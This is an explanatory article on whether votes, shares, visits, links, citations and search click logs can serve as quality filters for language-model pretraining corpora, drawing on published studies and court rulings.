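# Human readership and engagement signals as filters for pretraining data

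## How training corpora are filtered and where readership signals come in

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, using a huge body of text called the corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, but the people who build corpora discard most of what a crawler collects. A quality filter is any rule or model used to decide which documents to keep.

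Readership signals are one possible basis for such a filter. They include every recorded trace of people reading, voting for, sharing, linking to or citing a document. Engagement signals are the quick reactions among these: votes, likes, stars, replies and shares. WebText, one of the best-known early corpora, selected documents by vote count. Builders have since mostly moved to content classifiers, which score a document from its text alone.

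### From crawl to training run

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web crawls that goes back to 2008. No crawler can fetch every page, so it needs a rule for choosing which to fetch. Ostendorff (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a score for how close a host is to other hosts in the network of links. A host is one web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, with all the pages under it. Links therefore affect which pages are collected before any filtering begins.

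The next step is text extraction, which strips menus, advertisements and markup from each page. The choice of extractor affects model performance. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a testbed in which the training recipe stays fixed and only the data change. They scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on text from two dedicated extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5, compared with 20.7 for the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

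After extraction come rules, removal of duplicates, quality scoring and mixing, in an order that varies from team to team. The report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Olmo 3* (2025), has counts for each step:

1. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents, crawled up to the end of 2024.
2. Hand-written rules cut these to 38.8 billion. The rules drop addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that are too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English.
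3. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long strings that recur across pages, such as headers and footers, and left 9.7 billion.
4. Classifiers sorted the remainder into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 quality tiers.
5. To choose the mix, the team trained many very small models on different proportions of the sources, predicted from their results which proportions would work best, and drew the final corpus accordingly.

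That corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from the web and the rest from academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedias. It includes about one in eighty of the original web documents.

Newer pipelines use the same steps. Reflection AI started with 245 billion pages for its open-weight model Beam, and 97 billion remained after it removed exact copies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the remaining pages classified as English or technical contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies left 52.7 trillion, filtering with rules left 19.5 trillion, and filtering with classifiers left 9.7 trillion.

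The crude early rules are as suspect as the classifiers. Reflection AI found that the standard rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the mathematics, code and science text it had selected from the web. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) loosened the usual thresholds for *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan. They kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents at this step, while the usual thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion.

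### What "quality" means

Corpus builders use the word "quality" narrowly. Ostendorff defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a text will be for pretraining. This prediction is a stand-in for later benchmark scores, not a measure of intrinsic merit. The standard way to measure usefulness is an ablation, which compares otherwise identical models trained with and without one choice. *DataComp-LM* compares models on 53 tasks. Reflection AI mainly compared how much computation models needed to predict held-out web text equally well.

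A page can be true, well written and widely loved and still count as low quality if models trained on pages like it do no better on the tests. Li, Fang and colleagues found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for picking good training data. This weakens the case for filtering by what readers liked, though the study concerned people asked to rate documents, and readers who choose what to read may behave differently. The Beam results give somewhat more support to using judgments of quality. Reflection AI built a judge from a language model, tuned it until it agreed well with hand-picked labels, and trained a classifier on its judgments. That classifier agreed best with the judge and also produced the best models, with 1.35 times the compute efficiency of the *DataComp-LM* classifier.

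How much a filter helps, including one based on readership, depends on the amount of compute used for training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of many sizes on each for many passes. Small models did better on filtered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, with enough training steps, models did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that using no filter could become the best choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. That is about three million times the compute used to train GPT-3, so filtering will probably remain useful for a while.

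### WebText and its copies

In 2019 OpenAI needed a large and varied corpus for GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that the team tried Common Crawl and found much of it unintelligible. Checking a web scrape by hand would have cost too much, so the team used existing votes from Reddit, where users post links and vote them up or down. They scraped every outbound link with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

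This gave 45 million links. After deduplication and some cleaning, WebText contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, with no links from after December 2017. The team removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. They treated karma only as a heuristic indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The low threshold of 3 removes links that almost nobody cared about and does not rank the rest.

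GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. The contribution of the Reddit karma filter to those results is unknown, because Radford and colleagues compared the model with earlier systems, not with an identical model trained on pages selected without votes.

OpenAI never released WebText, so others rebuilt it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made the OpenWebTextCorpus, removing near-duplicates and every document under 128 tokens. They ended up with 8,013,769 documents totaling 40 gigabytes, like WebText, according to the documentation for the corpus's successor, *OpenWebText2*, from the research group EleutherAI. OpenWebText2 covers Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020 with a minimum combined score of 3, in all languages. EleutherAI also planned a raw version that would include each page's Reddit submission data so that researchers could try other thresholds.

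*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825-gibibyte collection of 22 datasets. One of them, OpenWebText2, supplies about a tenth of the training text. The paper describes net upvotes as a proxy for the quality of the linked page.

### The origin of the GPT-3 filter

Votes cover only the pages that somebody posted, and those pages held too little text for the next model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but an enlarged version of WebText held only 19 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, returned to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to find pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books. Those three sources supplied the positive examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages supplied the negative ones. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that used the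 words in a document to compute a score *s* between 0 and 1.

They did not cut at a fixed score. For each document they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly yields small values and now and then a large one, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. With their setting of 9 for the distribution's shape parameter, the chance of survival works out as

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

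The filter always keeps a document with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a document is about 42 percent at a score of 0.9, under 3 percent at 0.5, and one in 512 at 0. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages plus a few unlike anything in the reference set, and chose the filter's setting to match the scores that WebText pages received. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

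Reddit users' votes influenced GPT-3's training data in two ways. The enlarged WebText was included directly, with a weight of 22 percent in the training mix. In the much larger Common Crawl portion, the human signal was only indirect. A page could get in without having had a single reader if its vocabulary was close to that of text that Reddit users had picked or that Wikipedia editors or book authors had written. The GPT-3 paper's acknowledgements include the people who upvoted the content.

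Others soon copied the design. The Pile's Common Crawl portion was filtered with a classifier that had OpenWebText2 as its positive examples. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) applied the same kind of classifier at several strengths and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes from each setting. Gao found that aggressive filtering could make the models worse and suspected Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it. Filtering by resemblance also carried a social bias, which *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined by rebuilding the filter.

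In 2024 Li, Fang and colleagues put the choice of positive examples to a direct test, keeping the top tenth of documents each time. On the same 0-to-100 scale as before:

| Positive examples for the classifier | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 (instructions with answers) plus high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| A mix like GPT-3's: Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, books | 37.5 |
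| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

The set selected by karma came last, but the winning set was also partly selected by votes, since it included high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for plain explanations. The kind of text probably matters more than the votes, because both parts of the winning set consist of questions or requests with clear answers, as do most benchmarks. However, the experiment did not separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of votes. It also tested resemblance to text that had received votes, rather than the votes themselves.

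### Where links and votes enter today

Content classifiers are now the main way to filter training corpora. Ostendorff surveyed current pipelines and found that their quality signals are based only on a page's text, not its position in the web's link graph. The closest exceptions are domain blocklists and seed lists taken from social sites, such as the Reddit links used to build OpenWebText.

The quality classifiers in three corpus reports from 2025 and 2026 also use only a document's text, with no data about its readers. The *Olmo 3* classifier has the same two sets of positive examples as the *DataComp-LM* winner, plus chat conversations. Meituan's team had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents, then trained a small model to reproduce the labels, which included nine separate quality scores. Reflection AI used its language-model judge.

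The remaining signals from outside the text are scattered through the pipelines. *Olmo 3* and CuraWeb both apply blocklists, which identify sites that somebody judged to be spam or pornography but provide no information about other sites. For its PDF collection, the Olmo team started the crawler from academic sites and paper repositories. Reflection AI uses stars (bookmarks) and forks (copies for one's own use) from the code-sharing site GitHub only to decide which project's copy to keep when identical files occur in several projects, so the content stays regardless of these signals.

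The Olmo team deliberately gave up one such signal, the number of copies a document has on the web. Earlier work had found that documents with more copies tend to be somewhat better, but the team accepted losing this information to get a clean pool in which it could control repetition itself. Selection by links has done poorly in the few direct trials, which helps explain why corpus builders have been slow to return to it.

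### Filtering and weighting

A filter either keeps or drops each document. A sampling weight sets how many times a document appears in training. A weight of 0 excludes it, 1 includes it once, and 3 includes it three times. Filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

GPT-3's training data was weighted by dataset. Training made 2.9 passes over the enlarged WebText but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, so a page that Reddit users had approved counted between six and seven times as much as a page that only resembled an approved one.

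Later builders set the weights by quality tier. To get 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion, a plain filter takes the top quarter. The Olmo team got better models by taking several copies of the top 5 percent and filling the remainder with single copies of the next best. Its final corpus allowed up to seven repeats. Reflection AI kept the top nine of twenty tiers and repeated the best of them about twice, which was roughly 10 percent more compute-efficient than drawing evenly from the same nine.

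The distinction between filtering and weighting matters for readership signals because most web pages have no recorded votes. A filter based on votes has to exclude these pages, while weighting can keep sampling them at the ordinary rate and sample pages with known readers more often.

### Three separate hopes

Readership signals might earn a larger place in this pipeline for three reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

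Readership signals might help select better text. WebText was built on that assumption, and an ablation can show whether it holds. Improving on the raw crawl counts for less than it did in 2019, however. A signal now has to outperform a good content classifier or improve the results when added to one.

Readership signals might show that a page has a human audience. In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from real ones, and a classifier given only the text has no other evidence to use. A record of readers suggests that someone wanted the page, though it does not prove that a person wrote it. The test for such a signal is how well it separates pages with real human readers from pages that machines made for other machines.

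Readership signals such as votes and links might also be costly to fake. Anyone who controls a page's text can change its content score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and found that FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier for educational value, reversed its decision on about 7 percent of them, admitting pages it would otherwise have excluded. Votes and links come from outside the page, so manipulating them requires recruiting other people or creating fake votes and links. Whether that is expensive depends on prices and defences, which training runs can't measure.

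Readership signals need separate tests for whether they reflect a human audience, identify useful training text, and resist manipulation, because passing one test is little evidence of passing the others. A popular joke may teach a model almost nothing, and a table of melting points may be excellent training text even though hardly anyone has opened it. A vote count might improve benchmark scores for years, but once corpus builders announce that they use it, its reliability would depend partly on how much fake accounts cost.

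## Choosing a signal by what readers actually did

People can take most of the actions behind readership signals, such as voting on a post or reposting a link, without reading the document. The counts also depend on where the document appeared, who saw it first and how many people had already reacted. A corpus builder therefore needs to know how closely each kind of action is tied to reading and what else affects the counts.

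### Votes, likes and stars

Reddit, the source of WebText's votes, puts voting arrows beside each headline in a ranked list, so users can vote on a post without opening it. For *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recruited 309 registered users, who installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site for a year. The participants voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73 percent) they had opened neither the content nor the comments first.

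Almost a third of the participants who voted looked at the post or its comments before less than a fifth of their votes, while about 17 percent looked before at least four fifths of them. Frequent voters were no more likely than infrequent ones to vote without looking. About half of the participants voted in under 1 percent of their interactions, so a score reflects the views of a minority of visitors.

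The 73 percent figure is probably somewhat too high for the links that went into WebText. The extension recorded only activity on Reddit while the user was signed in, so it would count someone who had already read an article on a newspaper's site as voting without reading it. The figure also covers every kind of post, including pictures and jokes that a reader may understand from the headline alone, whereas WebText took only outbound links. Even allowing generously for this, a karma score is a poor count of readers because it mostly counts people who approved of a headline, some of whom had read further.

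Votes on Reddit comments and answers on question-and-answer sites are more closely tied to the text, because the site shows the text next to the voting buttons. A voter may still skip most of a long answer, but at least had it on the screen. This is a reason to trust votes on text the site hosts, such as explanations on r/ExplainLikeImFive, more than votes on pages elsewhere on the web.

GitHub stars are ambiguous in a different way. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, emailed developers who had recently starred one of the site's 5,000 most-starred projects to ask why. Of the 791 who answered, 52.5 percent said they liked the project, 51.1 percent wanted to find it again later, and 36.7 percent were using it or had used it. Many gave more than one reason. A star can therefore come from someone who has used a project for years or from someone who only plans to look at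 it later, and the project's star count doesn't separate the two.

A high star count also attracts more stars, because 73 percent of the respondents said they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which star counts had no strong correlation with downloads and installations. Stars bought from merchants are a further problem.

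### How early votes change later ones

Even if readers voted carefully, their votes would not be independent, because they can usually see the current score and the site uses it to decide what to show next. We can't measure this effect just by observing votes, since a post with many early votes may simply be good. Several research teams have therefore assigned early votes at random.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied 101,281 comments over five months on a news site they could not name, and gave some of the comments a vote as soon as they appeared. According to a press report in Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments received an upvote and 1,942 a downvote. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. Downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users' corrections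 cancelled out the further downvotes they attracted.

Part of this effect was a change of opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team tracked the same users over time and found little evidence that an early upvote only drew in people who like to vote positively. A larger share of users' votes were upvotes when a comment already had one. MIT News reported in 2013 that this herding effect appeared in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

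On Reddit the score also controls visibility. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program that picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later they recorded the score and subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, one upvote raised the final score by 11 percent on average and one downvote lowered it by 5 percent. Upvoted posts were 24.6 percent more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000. Delaying the vote by an hour made little difference to its effect.

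The same researchers ran a parallel experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments and found nearly the reverse of the unnamed site's result. An upvote did not significantly raise the average score, while a downvote cut it by 37 percent. They suggest that display rules explain much of this difference. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments of a thread by default, so in a long thread one downvote can push a comment out of sight. The unnamed site sorted comments by date, so votes could not change a comment's position. The size of the herding effect thus depends on the site's layout, and a correction estimated on one platform may be wrong for another.

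These results matter for WebText's threshold of 3 karma. In Glenski and Weninger's sample, at least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. Many posts therefore finish close to the threshold, where a single vote, plus any further votes it attracts, determines whether the linked page enters the corpus. A higher threshold would make single votes matter less, but it would also select more strongly for posts that benefited from an early lead.

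A low score is particularly weak evidence against a page. *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit* (Gilbert, 2013) found that Reddit users had overlooked 52 percent of very popular links when someone first posted them. The page was the same each time, so the difference must have come from timing, the headline, the forum or luck. Adding up the votes from all submissions of a link, as OpenWebText2 did with its combined score, reduces this problem for pages that are posted again, but doesn't help a good page that was posted only once, at a bad hour.

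The best evidence on how much popularity reflects quality comes from music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard of. Only some participants could see what earlier ones had chosen. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

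If web pages behave like songs, votes can help separate the very good from the very bad but are much less useful for ranking the pages in between. That favours using a low vote threshold, or a few broad tiers, over treating a page with 900 votes as three times as good as one with 300.

### Shares

Sharing takes slightly more commitment than voting, because the sharer's own followers see the result. It does not require more reading.

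Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016), in *Social Clicks*, compared shares on Twitter with visits. For a month in the summer of 2015, they followed links to the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, and took click counts from the link-shortening service bit.ly. Their data covered 59,088 links, 2.8 million shares and 9.6 million clicks. Their method of finding links favoured popular ones, so they gave more weight to rare ones, and estimated that 59 percent of all shared links received no clicks from Twitter.

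Gabielkov and colleagues measured whether anyone arrived from Twitter, so a person who read an article on the BBC's site and then tweeted it would leave no such click. That number therefore can't show what proportion of links people share without ever reading them, though Glenski and colleagues cite it that way. The unclicked links were also mostly obscure and made up only 15 percent of shares.

Share counts are bad at picking out the most-visited articles. Gabielkov and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten links received about 90 percent of the clicks, but the 6 percent of links with at least 90 shares received only 45 percent. The right threshold also varied widely between outlets. A filter could ignore Huffington Post links with fewer than 6 shares and still capture 90 percent of the clicks, but for Fox News the cutoff was 90 shares. A single share threshold for the whole web would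 therefore keep some publishers' articles and drop equally well-read ones from others.

In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75 percent of the forwarded links came from people who had not clicked on them first. Politically extreme links and links that matched the user's own politics got more of these shares without clicks, and partisans made more of them than neutral users did.

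This estimate covers a narrower range of links than the number of posts suggests. Because Meta adds random noise to the data to protect privacy, the team worked with links that had more than 2,395 shares, according to *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, an account from Snyder's university, NJIT. Almost no page in a web crawl is that popular, and people may treat a friend's recipe differently from a viral political story. Snyder also points out that some users may have read the material some other way. Still, the Facebook and Reddit studies reached similar figures using different methods on different sites, and in both, roughly three quarters of the reactions came before any click.

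### Visits and reading time

A visit is the first signal here that requires somebody to open the document, and visit counts also include the large majority of readers who never vote or share. In the Twitter data, people did nearly all of their sharing within hours, while a significant fraction of the clicks came over the following days. A signal based on visits would therefore depend less on a single burst of attention.

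Opening a page is only the start of reading, and placement strongly influences what people open. In Glenski and colleagues' logs, Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Their interest also fell sharply between positions 25 and 26, where Reddit starts a new page by default, even though the quality of the posts doesn't change there.

One remedy is to divide visits by exposure. Gabielkov and colleagues estimated exposure by adding up the followers of everyone who shared a link. Links that news outlets promoted through their official accounts had 60 percent of this potential audience but produced only 39 percent of the clicks. Articles that ordinary users picked out produced the rest. Raw visit counts would overrate the promoted headlines, and clicks per follower would correct some of that. The correction needs data on who could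 have seen each link, and follower counts are only a rough substitute because many followers never see a given tweet.

A long stay on a page is better evidence of reading than a click, but a browser can only record that the page was open or that someone scrolled, so a forgotten tab looks like deep interest. Reading time also favors long documents over short ones and confusing documents over clear ones. A page that gives someone a museum's opening hours in five seconds would score near the bottom, even though it met the reader's need. Comparing pages of similar length and purpose would help with this, but it requires a content classifier to sort them first.

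### Hyperlinks and citations

Links and citations come from people who write, and far fewer people write than click. The author of a page adds a link because readers might need the target, because the site's template includes it, because the target belongs to a friend or business partner, or because somebody paid. None of these reasons requires the author to have read the target. Link counts can also exaggerate the number of decisions behind them, because a single link placed in a site's footer appears on every page. Counting linking hosts instead of linking pages removes most of that duplication.

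Links accumulate over time, which favors old pages. They also have their own herding problem, because people link to what they can find, and search engines make well-linked pages easier to find. But a link can bring attention to material that would never win a vote. A programmer's link to a dull page of technical documentation is evidence that somebody found it useful, and headline-driven voting is likely to miss such pages.

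A scholarly citation normally means that a researcher considered a work relevant enough to name in print. Researchers should read what they cite, but nobody checks, and they can copy a reference from another paper's bibliography. Citation counts also depend heavily on the size of the field, the age of the work and the fame of its authors. Papers that describe a standard method are cited by people who only need the method, and some researchers cite a work to disagree with it. Comparing a paper with others from the same field and year removes part of the distortion.

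A Wikipedia citation has a more specific purpose, which is to show where a statement comes from. Adding one usually means looking at the relevant passage, and other editors can check the source and remove it. This makes a citation one of the better signs that a person consulted a document, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the document. An editor may cite a badly written local news report because only that report gives a date of birth. Citations are also limited to subjects that Wikipedia covers.

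### Engagement and what people say they want

Someone who reads a whole text and reacts to it may still not be glad to have read it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm selects posts that it predicts will get reactions. They asked users for their opinions of posts the algorithm had selected for them and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified angry posts that attacked political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it had selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the anger, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

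What this study implies for filtering a corpus depends on the type of reaction counted. A reply or repost may express outrage as easily as approval, so counting them would probably favour the study's divisive material. An upvote at least indicates approval. A bookmark suggests that the person expected the text to be useful, which is closer to what a corpus builder wants to know.

### AI judges and real readers

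Some current quality filters, including Reflection AI's and CuraWeb's, rely on a language model to rate texts. Readers' votes could add information that these filters lack, because a large study from September 2026 suggests that such models' ratings differ considerably from human readers' preferences.

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Raw vote counts would mostly have reflected how many readers each question attracted, so the team ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and sorted them into four levels of engagement. The main experiments used 900 questions with one real answer at each level.

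They then compared the rankings of four language-model judges with the real ones, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. The average correlations were −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.00 for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. The judges identified the most popular of the four answers between 8 and 16 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

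Noisy votes can't fully explain such low numbers. A simple predictor that used scores for an answer's logic, emotional appeal and expression reached a correlation of 0.36 with real engagement, so the text contains clues to what users will upvote. The judges missed those clues or weighted them wrongly.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to write answers aimed at each level of engagement. For higher levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among real answers, however, emotional appeal and memorable phrasing went with higher engagement, while explicit logic had a slightly negative association. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (0.95) but failed to rank real ones (−0.07).

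Most of the disagreement arises because the model strongly associates more explicit reasoning with popularity. In the detailed results for DeepSeek, the correlation between logic and real engagement was between about −0.11 and 0 for every type of question, so users barely penalised reasoning. For DeepSeek's own answers, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.68. The models that wrote the answers included Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models may predict upvotes better.

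The votes were not necessarily right where they disagreed with the models. Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 university students and graduates-in-training to compare AI-written answers with real ones, side by side and with the votes hidden. In 93 percent of 134 pairs, most of them thought the real answer looked more human, but in 60 percent, most preferred the AI-written one. People who have to read and choose between two answers apparently reward different things from people scrolling through a site, although the students' two judgments may have influenced each other because they appeared on the same page.

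Platform votes also reflect an answer's age, its author's reputation and the site's ranking. Comparing answers to the same question reduces these influences but doesn't remove them. For example, an answer posted in the first hour still competes for the same readers as one posted a year later.

The low correlations mean that votes contain information a language-model judge doesn't supply. But selecting text by votes could pull a corpus towards witty remarks and away from careful explanation. Votes are a more natural choice when the aim is to represent what human audiences respond to.

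### The signals side by side

The last column of the table gives the effort behind one genuine unit of each signal. Faking a unit can take much less effort.

| Signal | Act recorded | Need to read | Main distortion | Cost of producing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote or like on a linked page | Pressing a button beside a headline | None | Position in the list and earlier votes | One click |
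| Vote on a comment or answer | Pressing a button beside the text | Low, but the text is on screen | Earlier votes, time of posting, display rules | One click |
| GitHub star | Approving of a project or bookmarking it | None | Promotion and the visible star count | One click |
| Share | Passing a link on to followers | None | Headline, political loyalty, size of following | A click or two, seen by others |
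| Visit | Opening the page | Must open it, need not read it | Placement and promotion | One page load |
| Reading time | Keeping the page open | Moderate | Length of the text and idle tabs | Seconds to minutes of attention |
| Hyperlink | Adding a link to a page | None | Templates, age, search visibility | An edit to a page one controls |
| Scholarly citation | Naming a work in a paper | Expected, but nobody checks | Field size, age, copied references | A place in a published paper |
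| Wikipedia citation | Attaching a source to a statement | Usually the relevant passage | Which subjects Wikipedia covers | An edit that others can undo |

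## Obtaining the data and attaching it to documents

Anyone can download the links between websites, but most records of which pages people open and how long they stay belong to companies that run browsers and search engines. A corpus builder therefore often has to choose between a public signal that is only weakly related to reading and a better one that is expensive or unavailable.

### Open and licensed sources

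Links are the easiest signal to get because Common Crawl publishes a graph of the links between hosts, along with each host's harmonic centrality and its PageRank, a score that is high for hosts with links from other high-scoring hosts. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) calculated two more scores from a release with 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links. Katz centrality, which counts all the paths of links leading to a host and gives longer paths less weight, took under three hours on one GPU. Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others, took under six hours on four GPUs. Ostendorff compared host rankings in graphs up to about 15 months apart and found rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, so a builder doesn't need a new graph for every crawl.

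The Wikimedia Foundation publishes free view counts for every Wikipedia article and tries to separate human views from bot views. These counts can help weight Wikipedia articles but cover nothing else. Public rankings for the wider web include Tranco, which combines several other lists of popular sites, and Google's Chrome UX Report, which groups sites into broad popularity bands. These rankings cover whole sites rather than individual pages, and some can be manipulated.

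Reddit's votes were free to collect when OpenAI built WebText. In 2023 Reddit began charging for heavy automated access to its data, and in 2024 it signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI. Groups without a licence can still use older copies of the votes, such as those used to build OpenWebText2, but they have no dependable way to get new ones.

### Click logs in the Google antitrust case

Much of what the public knows about search logs comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and a second trial dealt with remedies.

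The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) wrote in its September opinion on remedies that Google logs which result a user clicks, how long the pointer hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user comes back from the page. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed the user, which can't be inferred from click counts alone. A Google system called Navboost collects this information in a table covering 13 months of queries and clicks from all users worldwide. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much data.

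A smaller sample of clicks can also be enough to train a good ranking model. Google trained RankEmbed, another of its ranking models, on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. RankEmbed used a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and produced better results.

Google also seems to have a popularity score based on visits recorded by the Chrome browser and the number of links between pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) quotes the judge, who notes that two exhibits suggest this. The government offered no testimony about the score, so the judge did not order Google to share it.

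Some court testimony counts against using click data for pretraining. A Google witness said the company had considered pretraining its Gemini models on search data but did not find the benefits worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI indicated that their companies did not train base models on such data either. It is unclear from the court's summary whether anyone had tried the cheaper option of using click totals only to choose which web pages to train on.

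The court's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) requires Google to give "qualified competitors" the click data behind RankEmbed and Glue, the larger log that includes Navboost's data. Google must provide this data at least twice, charging only its marginal cost. It must also provide a list of every page in its search index, with the date it first saw each page, a spam score and a marker for duplicates. The spam scores might be as useful as the click data for filtering a corpus.

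However, the terms rule out most corpus builders. A qualified competitor must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, so a university group would not qualify. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) adds a yearly recertification and names Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should pass it easily. Recipients may not share the data without permission, and they may use it only to serve users through a search engine, search ads or a generative AI product. A chatbot company could argue that choosing better training pages serves its users, but the judgment does not settle that point and leaves the detailed licence to be drafted later.

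No competitor had received the data by May 2026, when the judge refused to pause the order because sharing was "still months away", as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. Both sides have appealed, and they asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Privacy and the European order

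The European Union has gone further in specifying what Google must share. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web, anonymised data on queries, the results users saw, the position of each result and what users did next. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, recipients may use the data only to improve their search services and may not train general-purpose AI models on it. Using the data to select pages for training such a model would probably break the same rule. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google has appealed against the order, which sets a January 2027 deadline for sharing.

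The dispute is largely about privacy, because people type names, addresses and medical worries into search boxes. Google had offered a European dataset since 2024, but it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed the Commission's reasoning, reports that Google's thresholds removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries and 30 to 40 percent of total query volume. A full quarter of data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Only one company took a licence, and it has bought only a small sample.

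The new order replaces those thresholds. Google must remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, drop queries that are very long or contain rare terms, and ensure every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. Google still considers this inadequate. In April it said its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours under the Commission's draft rules, though the Commission revised its measures afterwards.

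A quality filter needs much less data than a search engine. Total clicks and impressions for each page would be enough, and the log holder could add these up without releasing any queries. Very small totals would still need protection, since a visit to a page that only two people know about can reveal something about both of them.

Dropping rare queries would also make specialised pages appear to have fewer readers than they do. If someone found a repair guide by searching for an obscure part number, the released data would not include that visit.

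Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, collects evidence of reading from users who opt in to its Web Discovery Project. They send anonymous records of their searches and the pages they visit, which Brave uses to build its search index. The index therefore draws on pages that somebody opened. However, people who choose a privacy-focused browser and then volunteer for data collection are unlikely to be typical readers.

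### Matching signals to pages

Once builders have a signal, they must attach it to the right text, usually by web address. One article may have several addresses, such as a mobile version or a link with a tracking code at the end. If builders don't merge these, the article's votes are split across several entries. But some sites put the article number after a question mark in the address, so deleting everything after that mark would combine thousands of unrelated pages.

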